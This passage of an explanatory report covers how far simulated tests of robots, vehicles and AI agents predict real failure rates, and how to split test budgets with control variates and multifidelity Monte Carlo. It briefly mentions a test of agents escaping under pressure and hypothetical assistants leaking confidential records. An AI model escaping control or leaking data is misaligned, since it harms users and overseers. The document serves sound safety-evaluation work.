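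Anthropic stresses that Siren measures how agents behave under pressure, not how often they escape in real use. If a company's instructions include explicit boundary rules, a test without those rules could give a rate several times too high for that company, and running another hundred thousand episodes of the same test would not correct the error.

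## How well do simulated results carry over to real vehicles and robots?

Measuring how far a simulated failure rate is from the real one requires running the same agent through the same scenarios in both settings. Robotics laboratories can do this fairly cheaply, because a robot arm or a model car can repeat a task hundreds of times without much harm. Roboticists call the program that controls a robot a policy, and usually report its success rate, which is one minus the failure rate.

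### Three measures of the gap

Average bias is the failure rate in simulation minus the failure rate in reality, over the same scenarios. An evaluator who knows this bias can subtract it from a simulated failure rate to estimate the real one, provided the bias stays the same for the next agent and set of scenarios.

Correlation across scenarios measures whether an agent tends to fail in the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. If it does, simulated runs help predict which real scenarios the agent is likely to fail in, and testers can use a small number of real runs to calibrate the results of a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms.

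Ranking agreement measures whether the simulator puts several agents in the right order. That is enough to choose between two versions of a policy, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough to release.

Robotics papers mostly report correlation across policies, where each data point is one policy's success rate. This correlation can be high even when there is none across scenarios. Suppose an agent fails in ten of a hundred scenarios in simulation and in ten different ones in reality. The failure rates match, so the average bias is zero, and if other agents show the same pattern at other failure rates, the correlation across agents is perfect. But a developer who relied on the simulation to fix the agent's real failures would study the wrong ten scenarios.

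A simulator can also rank policies perfectly while getting their failure rates badly wrong. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, which contains simulated copies of two real robot set-ups, and compared policies in the simulated and real versions over about 1,500 episodes. The table gives their drawer-opening results as failure rates, with 27 real trials per policy.

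| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 18.5% | 39.9% | +21.4 |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 29.6% | 53.7% | +24.1 |
| RT-1-X | 48.1% | 70.4% | +22.3 |
| RT-2-X | 66.7% | 84.3% | +17.6 |
| Octo-Base | 85.2% | 99.1% | +13.9 |

The simulator ranks the policies in the right order, but its failure rates are all too high. A buyer who wanted a failure rate below 25% would accept the fully trained RT-1 based on the real-robot tests and reject it based on the simulation. Some of the individual gaps could be due to chance, since 27 trials are few, but the average gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of only about 4. A sixth policy, taken from the start of RT-1's training, failed every simulated attempt, and the operators stopped its real drawer tests after two trials because it might damage the robot. Across all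 six policies, the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.983.

The same simulator does worse when the task is to close the drawers. RT-1-X comes first in simulation and third in reality, and two weaker policies also change places. To score such errors, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1{simulator orders i and j wrongly}

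Here R is a policy's real success rate and N is the number of policies. For each policy, the evaluator looks at the other policies that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and records the largest difference in real success rate. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. It is 0 for opening drawers and 0.123 for closing them, so in the closing task a policy's worst misordering involves a real difference of about 12 percentage points on average. An ordinary rank correlation would penalise a swap between two nearly equal policies as heavily as a swap between a good policy and a bad one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual linear correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

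Pooling several tasks gives more data points but can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs because four methods per task are too few for a stable ranking. But if some tasks are easy in both simulation and reality and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulator ranks the methods within each task at random. *H2RBench* therefore also reports MMRV for each task.

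The real results contain chance variation too. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) ran 1,340 episodes on a low-cost robot arm and found that when the same trained policy was tested twice on ten placements, the number of successes differed by two on average. Chance alone would give a difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time. This noise limits how strongly any simulator's results can correlate with real ones. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 16 points, about the same as the sampling error of ten real runs. Half of the variance in the real results is then noise, and even a perfect simulator would show a correlation of only about 0.71. Before paying for a better simulator, an evaluator who finds a low correlation should check whether more real runs would raise it.

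### Tuning a simulator until it predicts

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a wheeled robot in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator previously used for a public navigation contest. Each model drove five routes per layout, three times each, in both the room and the simulator, for 810 runs in total. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

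With the contest's settings, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.18. One cause was that Habitat let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stopped. The models had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts.

Kadian and colleagues then tuned two settings, whether sliding was on and how much random error to add to the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and adding no movement error raised the correlation for success to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five out of 36. They chose the settings that best fit the same nine models, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new ones. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.844 is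 also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97.

The best setting had no movement error, which is surprising because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error was wrong for their robot. Adding detail to a simulator makes it more predictive only if the detail matches reality.

In SIMPLER, Li, Hsu and colleagues tested three robot policies on drawer tasks while adding visual realism in parts: a photograph of the real room as background, realistic drawer textures, and realistic colours on the robot arm. With none of these, simulated and real success rates differed by 27 percentage points on average. With all three, the gap fell to 14 points, but with realistic drawers and arm and no photograph, it rose to 33. They suspect that a visually inconsistent scene confuses a policy more than a uniformly artificial one does. Because an upgrade can make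 predictions worse, an evaluator who adds realism one component at a time should repeat the matched simulated and real tests after each change.

Other details hardly affected the ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues varied the weight of a drinks can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper eightfold. The correlation across six policies stayed between 0.957 and 0.990 and the MMRV did not change, although such changes moved individual success rates by up to 15%. Measuring the can's weight accurately would waste money when choosing between policies, but could be worthwhile when estimating a failure rate.

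A simulator that predicts well for one group of policies may still fail for another. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing real robots with little human help, compared SIMPLER's simulated results with real ones for more policies. One, Open-π0, did very poorly at putting an aubergine in a sink in simulation but succeeded most of the time in reality. *AutoEval* concludes that the remaining gap between simulation and reality affects policies differently, so SIMPLER's usefulness depends on the policy under test. This is a serious problem for any correction based on past agents, because the agent that most needs testing is usually new.

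### Video models as test environments

Building a physics simulator takes months of work on shapes, textures and friction. Since about 2025, several groups have tried to replace it with a world model, a video generator that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. The robot's control policy receives the generated images, chooses its next movement, and the cycle repeats. Testers can create a new scenario with little more than a starting picture.

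The largest matched test comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, which adapted the company's Veo video generator to a two-armed robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction in familiar conditions, the predicted success rates put the versions in the right order but were consistently lower than the real ones.

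The team also edited the starting pictures to add coloured backgrounds, soft toys as distractions, or unfamiliar objects to pick up, then rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar objects most. It was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

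Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *ProWorld* that their world model sometimes showed a robot lifting an object it had failed to grasp, a fault that matters more for safety. World models learn largely from recordings of successful demonstrations, so their training data contains few examples of what follows a missed grasp. The team added 71 hours of failed attempts from a physics simulator to about 6,400 hours of other training data. They then compared three policies on four tasks, giving 12 pairs of generated and real success rates.

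The added failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but they changed the generated success rates noticeably. The line relating the generated success rate y to the real one x, both in per cent, went from y = 0.76x + 18.41 to y = 0.82x + 10.53. For a policy that never succeeds, the first line gives a success rate of 18% and the second gives 11%. Even with the added failures, the world model overestimates success rates below about 58% and underestimates those above it. A policy with a real failure rate of 10% would appear to fail about 16% of the time. On the same 12 pairs, two other world models had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67.

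*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.983 across six policies and 90 matched sessions each. Its world model received the policy's whole sequence of movements in advance, and a language model judged the resulting video. That is an easier test than ProWorld's, because the policy never had to react to generated images, so errors in them could not change its behaviour.

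World models err in different directions. Tasks were harder in Veo than in reality, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it tested made tasks easier, though with only five real runs per policy and task. Correcting a model's average success rate would still leave errors on individual episodes. *DreamTrue* (2026) checked an earlier model, Ctrl-World, against a physics simulator on 240 episodes. Ctrl-World's videos showed success in 26 episodes that had failed in the simulator, yet its overall success rate was only 5.4 points too high. That implies it also showed failure in about 13 episodes that had succeeded, so roughly 16% of its verdicts were wrong.

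### False failures and missed failures

The two kinds of wrong verdict have very different consequences. Testers lose time checking a false failure, which occurs in simulation but not in reality. The simulated results give them no reason to look for a missed failure, which occurs in reality but not in simulation.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, counted both kinds with a one-sixteenth-scale model car. They built a simulated copy of its 11-metre track from a photograph and matched the camera, speed and steering. Three neural networks drove the car by following the lane. In normal conditions, each could complete 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then corrupted the camera images during driving in 19 ways, such as blur, fog or low contrast, each at five strengths. Each combination ran for one lap on the real track and one in simulation.

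| Image corruption | Laps per setting | Failed in simulation | Failed on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Weather | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| All | 285 | 69% | 72% |

On average, the simulator was off by only three points, but largely because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It understated the danger of changes in brightness and contrast by 24 points and overstated the danger of lower resolution by 11. The average would be badly misleading for a car that would work mainly at dusk. Compared lap by lap, results were equally severe in simulation and reality in 58% of cases, worse in simulation in 15%, and worse in reality in 27%.

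The car passed 86 tests in simulation but failed 25 of them on the real track, and in 21 of those failures it left the track and could not return. Some of the disagreement must be chance, since each test ran only once in each setting. Some may also come from the networks, because Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each one for each setting. Testing the same network in both settings would isolate the simulator's share of the disagreement.

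Deliberate attacks had the opposite result. Stocco and colleagues computed a pattern to push the steering to one side and added it to the camera images, either throughout the lap or only near a curve. In 36 matched tests, the result was worse in simulation 16 times and never worse in reality, probably because real images are noisier, which disrupts the pattern. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone. But even if the 36 tests were independent, they would be consistent with the real result being worse up to 8% of the time.

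More simulated episodes or a better search may uncover a missed failure, but only if the simulator includes its cause. Habitat's sliding robots, for example, could not get stuck against a wall, and the car in the simpler of Sorokin and colleagues' two braking simulators could not misread a laser scan. If 30% of an agent's real failures have causes that the simulator lacks, even a search that found every failure in the simulator would miss that 30%. The estimated failure rate would also be 30% too low, unless false failures happened to make up the difference.

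Evaluators can measure how often a simulator misses failures only by taking scenarios that passed in simulation and running them on the real system. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail in reality takes 300 such runs without a failure. Evaluators still need real episodes when the tolerable failure rate is low, because showing that a simulator misses very little takes about as many real runs as measuring a low failure rate directly.

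When the aim is to find failures, measuring a network's uncertainty in simulation can help choose which tests to repeat on the real track. Stocco and colleagues measured this uncertainty by switching off random parts of each network and recording how much its steering varied. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-average uncertainty would have avoided 44 of the 86 real tests and still caught 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed. A random half would have caught about 12. In the other four failures, the car left the track for good, but the network's uncertainty in simulation was too low for those tests to be selected.

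World models can help find failures where real tests would be dangerous. The Gemini Robotics team generated scenes that combined a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a hot object, with some ambiguity about how to carry out the request, and used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones. They ran the policy in generated video and then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot. A false failure in this setup leads to one careful laboratory check, which is worth doing to avoid a real accident. But the team did not run this check on scenes that looked safe in video, so any failures the video missed would have gone unnoticed.

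### What vehicle regulators ask of a simulator

Car makers must justify their simulators to an approval authority before relying on them. Stocco and colleagues note that standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the US road-safety agency require physical tests alongside simulated ones. In Europe, the main framework comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose guidelines for assessing automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests and an audit of the manufacturer. The European Union adopted a similar framework in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

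In both documents, a simulator's credibility depends on the purpose it is used for. The authority considers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces physical measurements, whether its data and code are sound, whether the staff are competent to use it, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer chooses the measures for comparing simulated and physical tests, states how much accuracy the purpose requires, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. The comparison scenarios have to cover as much of the vehicle's intended operating conditions as possible. Such comparisons would reveal the error in a simulator like Stocco and colleagues', which was accurate on average but wrong about brightness.

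The 2022 regulation does not set a minimum number of matched tests or simulated runs. The manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is sufficient, and the authority can run its own physical tests to check the simulator. The regulation gives an indicative safety target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing directly that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The matched tests that support a simulator are far too few to rule out that it misses failures this rare.

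## How should runs be divided between a cheap and an accurate environment when the aim is a failure rate?

An evaluator can split a fixed budget between the two environments, using runs in the accurate one to estimate the failure rate and runs in the cheap one to reduce the estimate's chance error. If the evaluator chooses scenarios at random, the cheap environment's bias does not affect the estimate. The benefit of splitting the budget depends on how much each environment costs and how strongly their results correlate across scenarios.

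### Correcting a small sample

A small random sample of scenarios is usually a little harder or easier than average, and cheap runs can show which. Suppose an evaluator runs an office assistant through 100 random scenarios in both environments. It fails 12 in the accurate environment and 15 in the cheap one, including 10 that it fails in both. The evaluator then runs 900 more scenarios in the cheap environment only, and the assistant fails 10% of them. The first 100 scenarios were therefore probably harder than average, so the accurate environment's 12% failure rate is probably too high.

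Let F be the result of a scenario in the accurate environment, equal to one for a failure and zero otherwise, and let G be the result in the cheap environment. With n paired runs and k extra cheap runs, the corrected estimate is

estimate = (mean of F over the pairs) + β × (mean of G over the extra runs − mean of G over the pairs)

Statisticians call G a control variate. The weight β sets how much of the shift in the cheap results to apply to the accurate ones. Here the best weight is about 0.58, so the estimate is 12% + 0.58 × (10% − 15%), or about 9.1%.

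The two means of G have the same expected value, so the bracket averages zero however biased the cheap environment is. For a fixed β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F − βG)/n + β² Var(G)/k

A larger β cancels more of the noise in F, up to a point, but adds noise from the extra runs. The best value is β = [k/(k + n)] × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which gives

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

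*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for tests of vehicles and robots. In the office example, ρ is 0.71 and k/(k + n) is 0.9, so the variance falls by 45%. Without the cheap runs, the evaluator would have needed about 180 accurate runs to get the same variance.

Adding more cheap runs brings k/(k + n) closer to one, but the variance cannot fall below (1 − ρ²) Var(F)/n. With a correlation of 0.7, about half the variance remains no matter how many cheap runs are added. To reduce the variance further, the evaluator needs more runs in the accurate environment or a cheap environment that tracks it better.

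The method requires the paired and extra scenarios to come from the same distribution. If the evaluator picks the paired scenarios because they look dangerous, the bracketed term no longer averages zero, which biases the estimate. Luo and colleagues note that real test data often overrepresents interesting or safety-critical situations, and suggest reweighting the data as in importance sampling.

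### The best split

Cheap runs use up money that could have bought accurate ones. Let w be the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of the cost of an accurate run, and let r be the number of cheap runs, including the paired ones, for each accurate run. If an accurate run costs 1, a budget of B buys n = B/(1 + wr) accurate runs. Since k/(k + n) equals 1 − 1/r, the variance becomes

(Var(F)/B) × (1 + wr) × (1 − ρ² + ρ²/r)

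Minimising this over r gives

best r = √[ρ² / (w(1 − ρ²))]

With that ratio, the variance is the following multiple of what the same budget would achieve with accurate runs alone:

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)²

This is the two-environment case of multifidelity Monte Carlo, which Peherstorfer and colleagues describe for any number of models. The combination beats accurate runs alone only if the multiple is below one, which requires

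ρ > 2√w/(1 + w)

If an accurate run uses 32 units and a cheap run uses one, w is 1/32 and the break-even correlation is about 0.34. A budget of 3,200 units would cover 100 accurate runs alone.

| Correlation | Accurate runs | Cheap runs | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of accurate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 296 | 9% | 110 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 472 | 30% | 142 |
| 0.9 | 73 | 856 | 65% | 282 |
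| 0.95 | 65 | 1,119 | 77% | 434 |

The best split still puts most of the money into the accurate environment. Cheap runs take 15% of the budget at a correlation of 0.7 and 27% at 0.9. Splitting the budget evenly at 0.7 would buy 50 accurate runs and 1,600 cheap ones, and the variance would be 5% higher than with accurate runs alone. Smaller departures from the best split matter little, since anything from 75 to 90 accurate runs reduces the variance by at least 26%.

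When the two environments take nearly the same time to run, combining them is worthwhile only if the correlation between their results is very high. In Sorokin and colleagues' braking test, the simpler simulator ran only 1.8 times faster than the accurate one, so the correlation would have to exceed 0.96. In their lane-change test, the simpler simulator ran about four times faster, which lowers the threshold to 0.8.

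An evaluator can also use the formula to decide whether to improve the cheap environment. Suppose better error messages and more realistic stored data would raise the correlation from 0.7 to 0.8. If these changes doubled the cost of a cheap run, the reduction in variance would rise from 30% to 36%, so the upgrade would be worthwhile. If they quadrupled the cost, the reduction would fall to 22%. Lowering the cost of cheap runs has a limited effect, because even free runs would reduce the variance by only 49% at a correlation of 0.7.

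These figures exclude set-up costs. At a correlation of 0.7, combining cheap and accurate runs costs about 2,250 units, which is 950 less than the 100 accurate runs needed for the same precision. If the cheap environment costs more than 950 units to build, it is not worth building for a single test, but it might be for a series of tests.

The correlation can also change with the agent. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to training an agent in two environments, and adjusts the split as the agent learns. An evaluator testing successive versions of an agent has a similar reason to recheck the correlation for each version.

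### Why rare failures gain less

For a failure rate, the correlation that matters is between the two environments' pass/fail results. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that this correlation depends on how consistently the models class the same situation as safe or failed. When failures are rare, the two environments' results can match almost all the time and still have a low correlation.

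Suppose an agent fails in 1% of scenarios in the accurate environment. The cheap environment shows failures in 3%, including four fifths of the true ones. The two verdicts agree in 97.6% of scenarios, but mostly because both environments show the agent succeeding. The correlation is

ρ = (0.008 − 0.01 × 0.03) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.45

When w is 1/32, the variance falls by only 6%. The 3,200 units would have been enough for 100 accurate runs, with one expected failure. The lower variance reduces the estimate's relative error from about 100% to about 97%.

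For rare failures, the correlation is close to the square root of the product of two shares: the share of true failures that the cheap environment catches, and the share of its reported failures that are true. In the example, these are 80% and 27%. If the cheap environment caught every true failure but still showed failures in 3% of scenarios, the reduction in variance would be 15%. If it still missed a fifth of the true failures but showed failures in only 1% of scenarios, the reduction would be 45%. An evaluator estimating a rate may therefore gain more from removing false failures, while one looking for faults to fix would care more about missed failures.

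The cheap environment can help more with rare failures if the evaluator uses it to choose which scenarios to run in the accurate one. With the same 3,200 units, the evaluator could run 640 scenarios in the cheap environment, which would show failures in about 19. The rest of the budget would cover accurate runs of those 19 and 61 of the others chosen at random, with each group weighted by its share of all scenarios. This reduces the variance by about 55%, compared with 6% for the control variate. About 70% of the remaining variance comes from failures that the cheap environment missed. Chaudhuri and Willcox similarly recommend control variates when the cheap model is informative across the whole range of situations, and importance sampling when failures are concentrated in a small region.

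Combining the environments also lowers the budget at which accurate runs become worthwhile. In the earlier example, with a true failure rate of 2% and a rate of 3% in the cheap environment, accurate runs alone became the better choice at about 3,630 units. If the cheap environment also detects four fifths of the true failures in that example, combining the two lowers this threshold to about 2,940 units. Below that, cheap runs alone still have the smaller typical error, provided the bias is only one percentage point.

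Language-model agents add another difficulty, because repeats of the same scenario can end differently. For the earlier example of an agent that fails half the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the others, the correlation between two runs of each scenario in the same environment is only 0.47. Even a perfect copy of the accurate environment would correlate with it no more strongly than that, and at 1/32 of the cost it would reduce the variance by just 7%.

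Averaging several cheap runs of each scenario removes some of this noise and can raise the correlation to as much as 0.69, but it multiplies the cost. With w at 1/32, averaging five cheap runs per scenario gives a worse estimate than accurate runs alone. If a cheap run cost a thousandth as much as an accurate one, averaging ten would reduce the variance by 32% instead of 20%. Luo and colleagues leave the best number of repeats to future work.

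### Graded scores

A graded score can carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict. For example, the number of confidential files an assistant opens before sending an email may help predict whether it will send one of them to the wrong person. The evaluator can use such a score as G in the cheap environment and keep the verdict as F, so the estimate is still a failure rate.

Scoring outcomes by severity in both environments usually gives a higher correlation between them but changes the quantity being estimated. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe two measures of severity that suit safety tests. Conditional value-at-risk is the average severity of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The buffered probability of failure is the fraction of all outcomes, counted from the worst down, whose average severity equals the failure threshold.

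Suppose failure means leaking more than ten records, and that in 100 episodes an assistant leaks 25, 8, 5 and 2 records in four of them and none in the rest. Only one episode is a failure, so the failure rate is 1%. The worst four episodes average exactly ten records, so the buffered probability is 4%. The buffered probability includes near misses, but a company that promised a failure rate below 2% would still need to know the failure rate itself.

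### Tests on cars and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues tried control variates in three settings. The first used nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving scenarios. Other road users followed fixed paths in the cheap simulation and reacted to the car in the expensive one. With 565 paired runs at intersections and 1,320 extra cheap runs, the variance of the estimate fell by up to 22%.

They then trained a small neural network to predict the accurate environment's result from all the cheap environment's measurements and some features of the scene, and used its prediction as G. This raised the reduction to 35%. In scenes near a long vehicle, 303 paired runs estimated the car's average distance from its expected path as precisely as 715 runs in the accurate environment alone.

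In the second setting, Luo and colleagues ran the same driving software in real drives and in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the deviation from the lane centre. For intersections, they had 138 real drives with simulated counterparts and 781 extra simulated drives. For curved roads, they had 75 and 423. The correlations between real and simulated measurements exceeded 0.9, and adding the simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimates by between 69.5% and 82.9%. In the best case, it would have taken 807 real drives to reach the same precision without the simulator.

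This is close to the most that the method could achieve with this number of simulated drives. Even a perfect correlation would have reduced the variance by only 85%, because the simulated average has its own sampling error. These estimates are also averages of distances, which vary on every drive. A crash rate is harder to estimate, because two environments can give very similar typical distances but different results for the few drives that end in a collision. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on averages can miss problems in particular conditions, and suggest extending the method to the worst outcomes.

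The third setting was much less favourable. A four-legged robot tried to walk at a commanded velocity for two seconds, and the researchers measured its average error in 200 real runs, their simulated counterparts, and 400 extra simulations. The correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by about 0.3%. A learned mapping that also took account of the commanded velocity raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

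Luo and colleagues write that this reduction would otherwise have required 38% more real tests. The figure comes from comparing 200 real runs with 145, but the 145 excludes the 50 pairs used to train the mapping. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, a 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to adding about 13 runs to the 200, while 38% more tests would mean adding 76.

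A learned mapping is more attractive if it can be trained without the pairs needed for the estimate. In the nuPlan tests, a network trained only on other kinds of scene still improved the correlation. An evaluator of office agents might similarly train a mapping on earlier versions of the agent. If the mapping predicted the new version badly, it would save less, but it would not bias the estimate as long as the evaluator applied it in the same way to the paired and extra runs.

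### Sixty paired trials on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues combined real and simulated trials of a robot arm using prediction-powered inference. Statisticians developed this method to combine a small number of reliable labels, such as human annotators' classifications of galaxy images, with many predictions from a machine-learning model. In the robot version, called SureSim, the simulator supplies the predictions:

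estimate = (mean simulated score over all scenarios) + (mean of real score minus simulated score over the pairs)

The second term, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's average bias. The full estimator is in practice the control-variate estimator with β fixed at or close to one.

The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between. To reduce noise, they used the same random seed in both settings and, for each real starting position, averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different positions.

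They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general-purpose model they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials, and they repeated the analysis on 100 random draws from their data.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on varied objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
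| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The last test shows what can happen when an agent rarely fails. With the hardest starting position removed, π0 had an average real score of 0.98, which left little variation for the simulator to predict, so subtracting the simulated scores added noise and doubled the variance. The increase can be even larger for rare yes-or-no failures. In the earlier example, where the true failure rate was 1% and the rate in the cheap environment was 3%, fixing β at one would multiply the variance by about 2.4, even with unlimited cheap runs. The best β in that example is at most 0.26.

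With π0 and four starting positions, SureSim's confidence interval had almost stopped narrowing after 500 extra simulations. Badithela and colleagues then drew up to 50,000 simulations by reusing objects, and found no further gain beyond about 5,000. The remaining width came from the rectifier, which SureSim can estimate only from the 60 pairs.

The choice of extra objects can also bias the estimate. In the same test, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If the library objects were harder than the real ones, the correction would wrongly lower the estimate by nearly five points. An office evaluator would face the same problem after pairing real customer requests and generating the extra ones with a language model.

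### Confidence intervals from small samples

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. Badithela and colleagues object that the control-variate method puts an estimated variance into formulas that need the true variance. With few pairs, the estimated variance may be too small by chance, which makes the interval too narrow. SureSim instead uses a procedure that guarantees the stated confidence at any sample size, provided that the scores have known limits and the scenarios come from the same distribution.

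To check this with a true average they could calculate closely, they treated one simulator as the real world and the same simulator with different lighting as the cheap environment. They used 100 pairs of runs, with a correlation of about 0.97, and calculated the true value from 400 further runs. The control-variate intervals contained that value less often as the number of extra simulations grew. At higher confidence levels, these intervals were also no longer narrower than ones based on the 100 runs alone, while SureSim's still were. The check is somewhat noisy because the true value comes from only 400 runs.

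The guarantee makes the interval wider than a large-sample approximation would. For the tomato policy, the variance of the real scores was about twice that of the rectifier, which in a large sample would make the interval about 28% narrower than with real trials alone. SureSim's interval was 14% narrower, at 0.16 compared with 0.187.

The objection matters most when failures are rare. If an agent fails in 1% of scenarios, 60 accurate runs have a 55% chance of containing no failures. In that case the estimated variance and correlation are both zero, and a control-variate interval would run from 0% to 0%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in the accurate runs should report that limit, however many cheap runs there are.

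### More than two environments

An evaluator of office agents may have three environments to choose from: tools imitated by a language model, a sandbox with working code, and a full copy of the company's system. Multilevel Monte Carlo starts with the average result in the cheapest environment and adds the average change at each step up:

E[F₃] = E[F₁] + E[F₂ − F₁] + E[F₃ − F₂]

Here F₁ is the result in the cheapest environment and F₃ is the result in the most accurate. Most runs go to the cheapest environment. Only a few go to the last difference, between the two most accurate environments, which should vary little if those two agree. The method works well for physical simulations on finer and finer grids, where neighbouring grids give similar answers and engineers can predict how fast the differences shrink. Environments for language-model agents do not form such a regular series.

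Multilevel Monte Carlo subtracts results without weighting them, so it can do worse than accurate runs alone. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (Rex and Qian, 2026) gives the condition for two neighbouring levels. With the same number of accurate runs, the variance rises if the correlation between the levels is below half the ratio of the cheaper level's standard deviation to the accurate one's. For failure rates of 3% in the cheap environment and 1% in the accurate one, that threshold is 0.86, well above the correlation of 0.45 in the earlier example.

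Multifidelity Monte Carlo gives each environment its own weight and doesn't require the environments to form a regular series. Every scenario run in a more accurate environment also runs in all the cheaper ones. Suppose the full copy costs 32 units per run and the sandbox costs four, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The best split reduces the variance by 43%. Adding imitated tools at one unit per run, with a correlation of 0.7 to the full copy, lowers the reduction slightly, to 42%, because the sandbox already supplies most of the information. If imitated tools cost a tenth of a unit per run, the reduction would rise to 54%.

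The benefit of adding environments is also limited. Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* that, for a given number of accurate runs, multifidelity Monte Carlo can never reduce the variance by more than a single cheap model would if its average were known exactly. With the sandbox's correlation of 0.9, the limit is an 81% reduction. They designed estimators that exceed this limit by using the cheap models jointly, but evaluators then have to find the best split of runs by numerical optimisation.

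Rex and Qian have since derived a formula for the best split in a broad class of these estimators. Let a_i be the part of the accurate result's variance that environment i explains beyond what the cheaper environments explain. For the accurate environment, it is the part that none of the others explains. If c_i is the cost per run and B the budget, the number of runs in environment i should be

m_i = B × √(a_i/c_i) / Σ_j √(a_j c_j)

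The formula holds when cheaper environments get more runs than more accurate ones. With two environments, it gives the same split as the rule above.

The formulas produce fractions of runs, which matters when the budget covers only a few accurate runs. With 160 units and a correlation of 0.7, the best split in the earlier example is 4.3 accurate runs and 23.6 cheap ones. Rounding both down leaves nine units unspent. Rex and Qian propose adding one run at a time, each time choosing the environment that reduces the variance most per unit of cost. Their procedure would give four accurate runs and 32 cheap ones, which uses the whole budget.

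Safety tests usually measure several kinds of failure at once, and one division of the budget has to serve them all. Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest*, replace ρ² in the allocation formulas with an average across the measurements. Suppose an evaluator tracks data leaks and overspending, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 and equal variances. The squared correlations average 0.45, so the evaluator should split the budget as if there were one measurement with a correlation of 0.67.

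One kind of failure can also help predict another. For example, an agent that overspends in the cheap environment might be more likely to leak data in the accurate one. But using these links means estimating many more quantities from the same few pairs. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work where the weights became unstable with 21 measurements and 100 trial runs, and other work where estimates based on too few trial runs were worse than estimates from accurate runs alone. With few pairs, it is safer to use a separate weight for each kind of failure, or one weight for all of them.

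### The accurate environment's own bias

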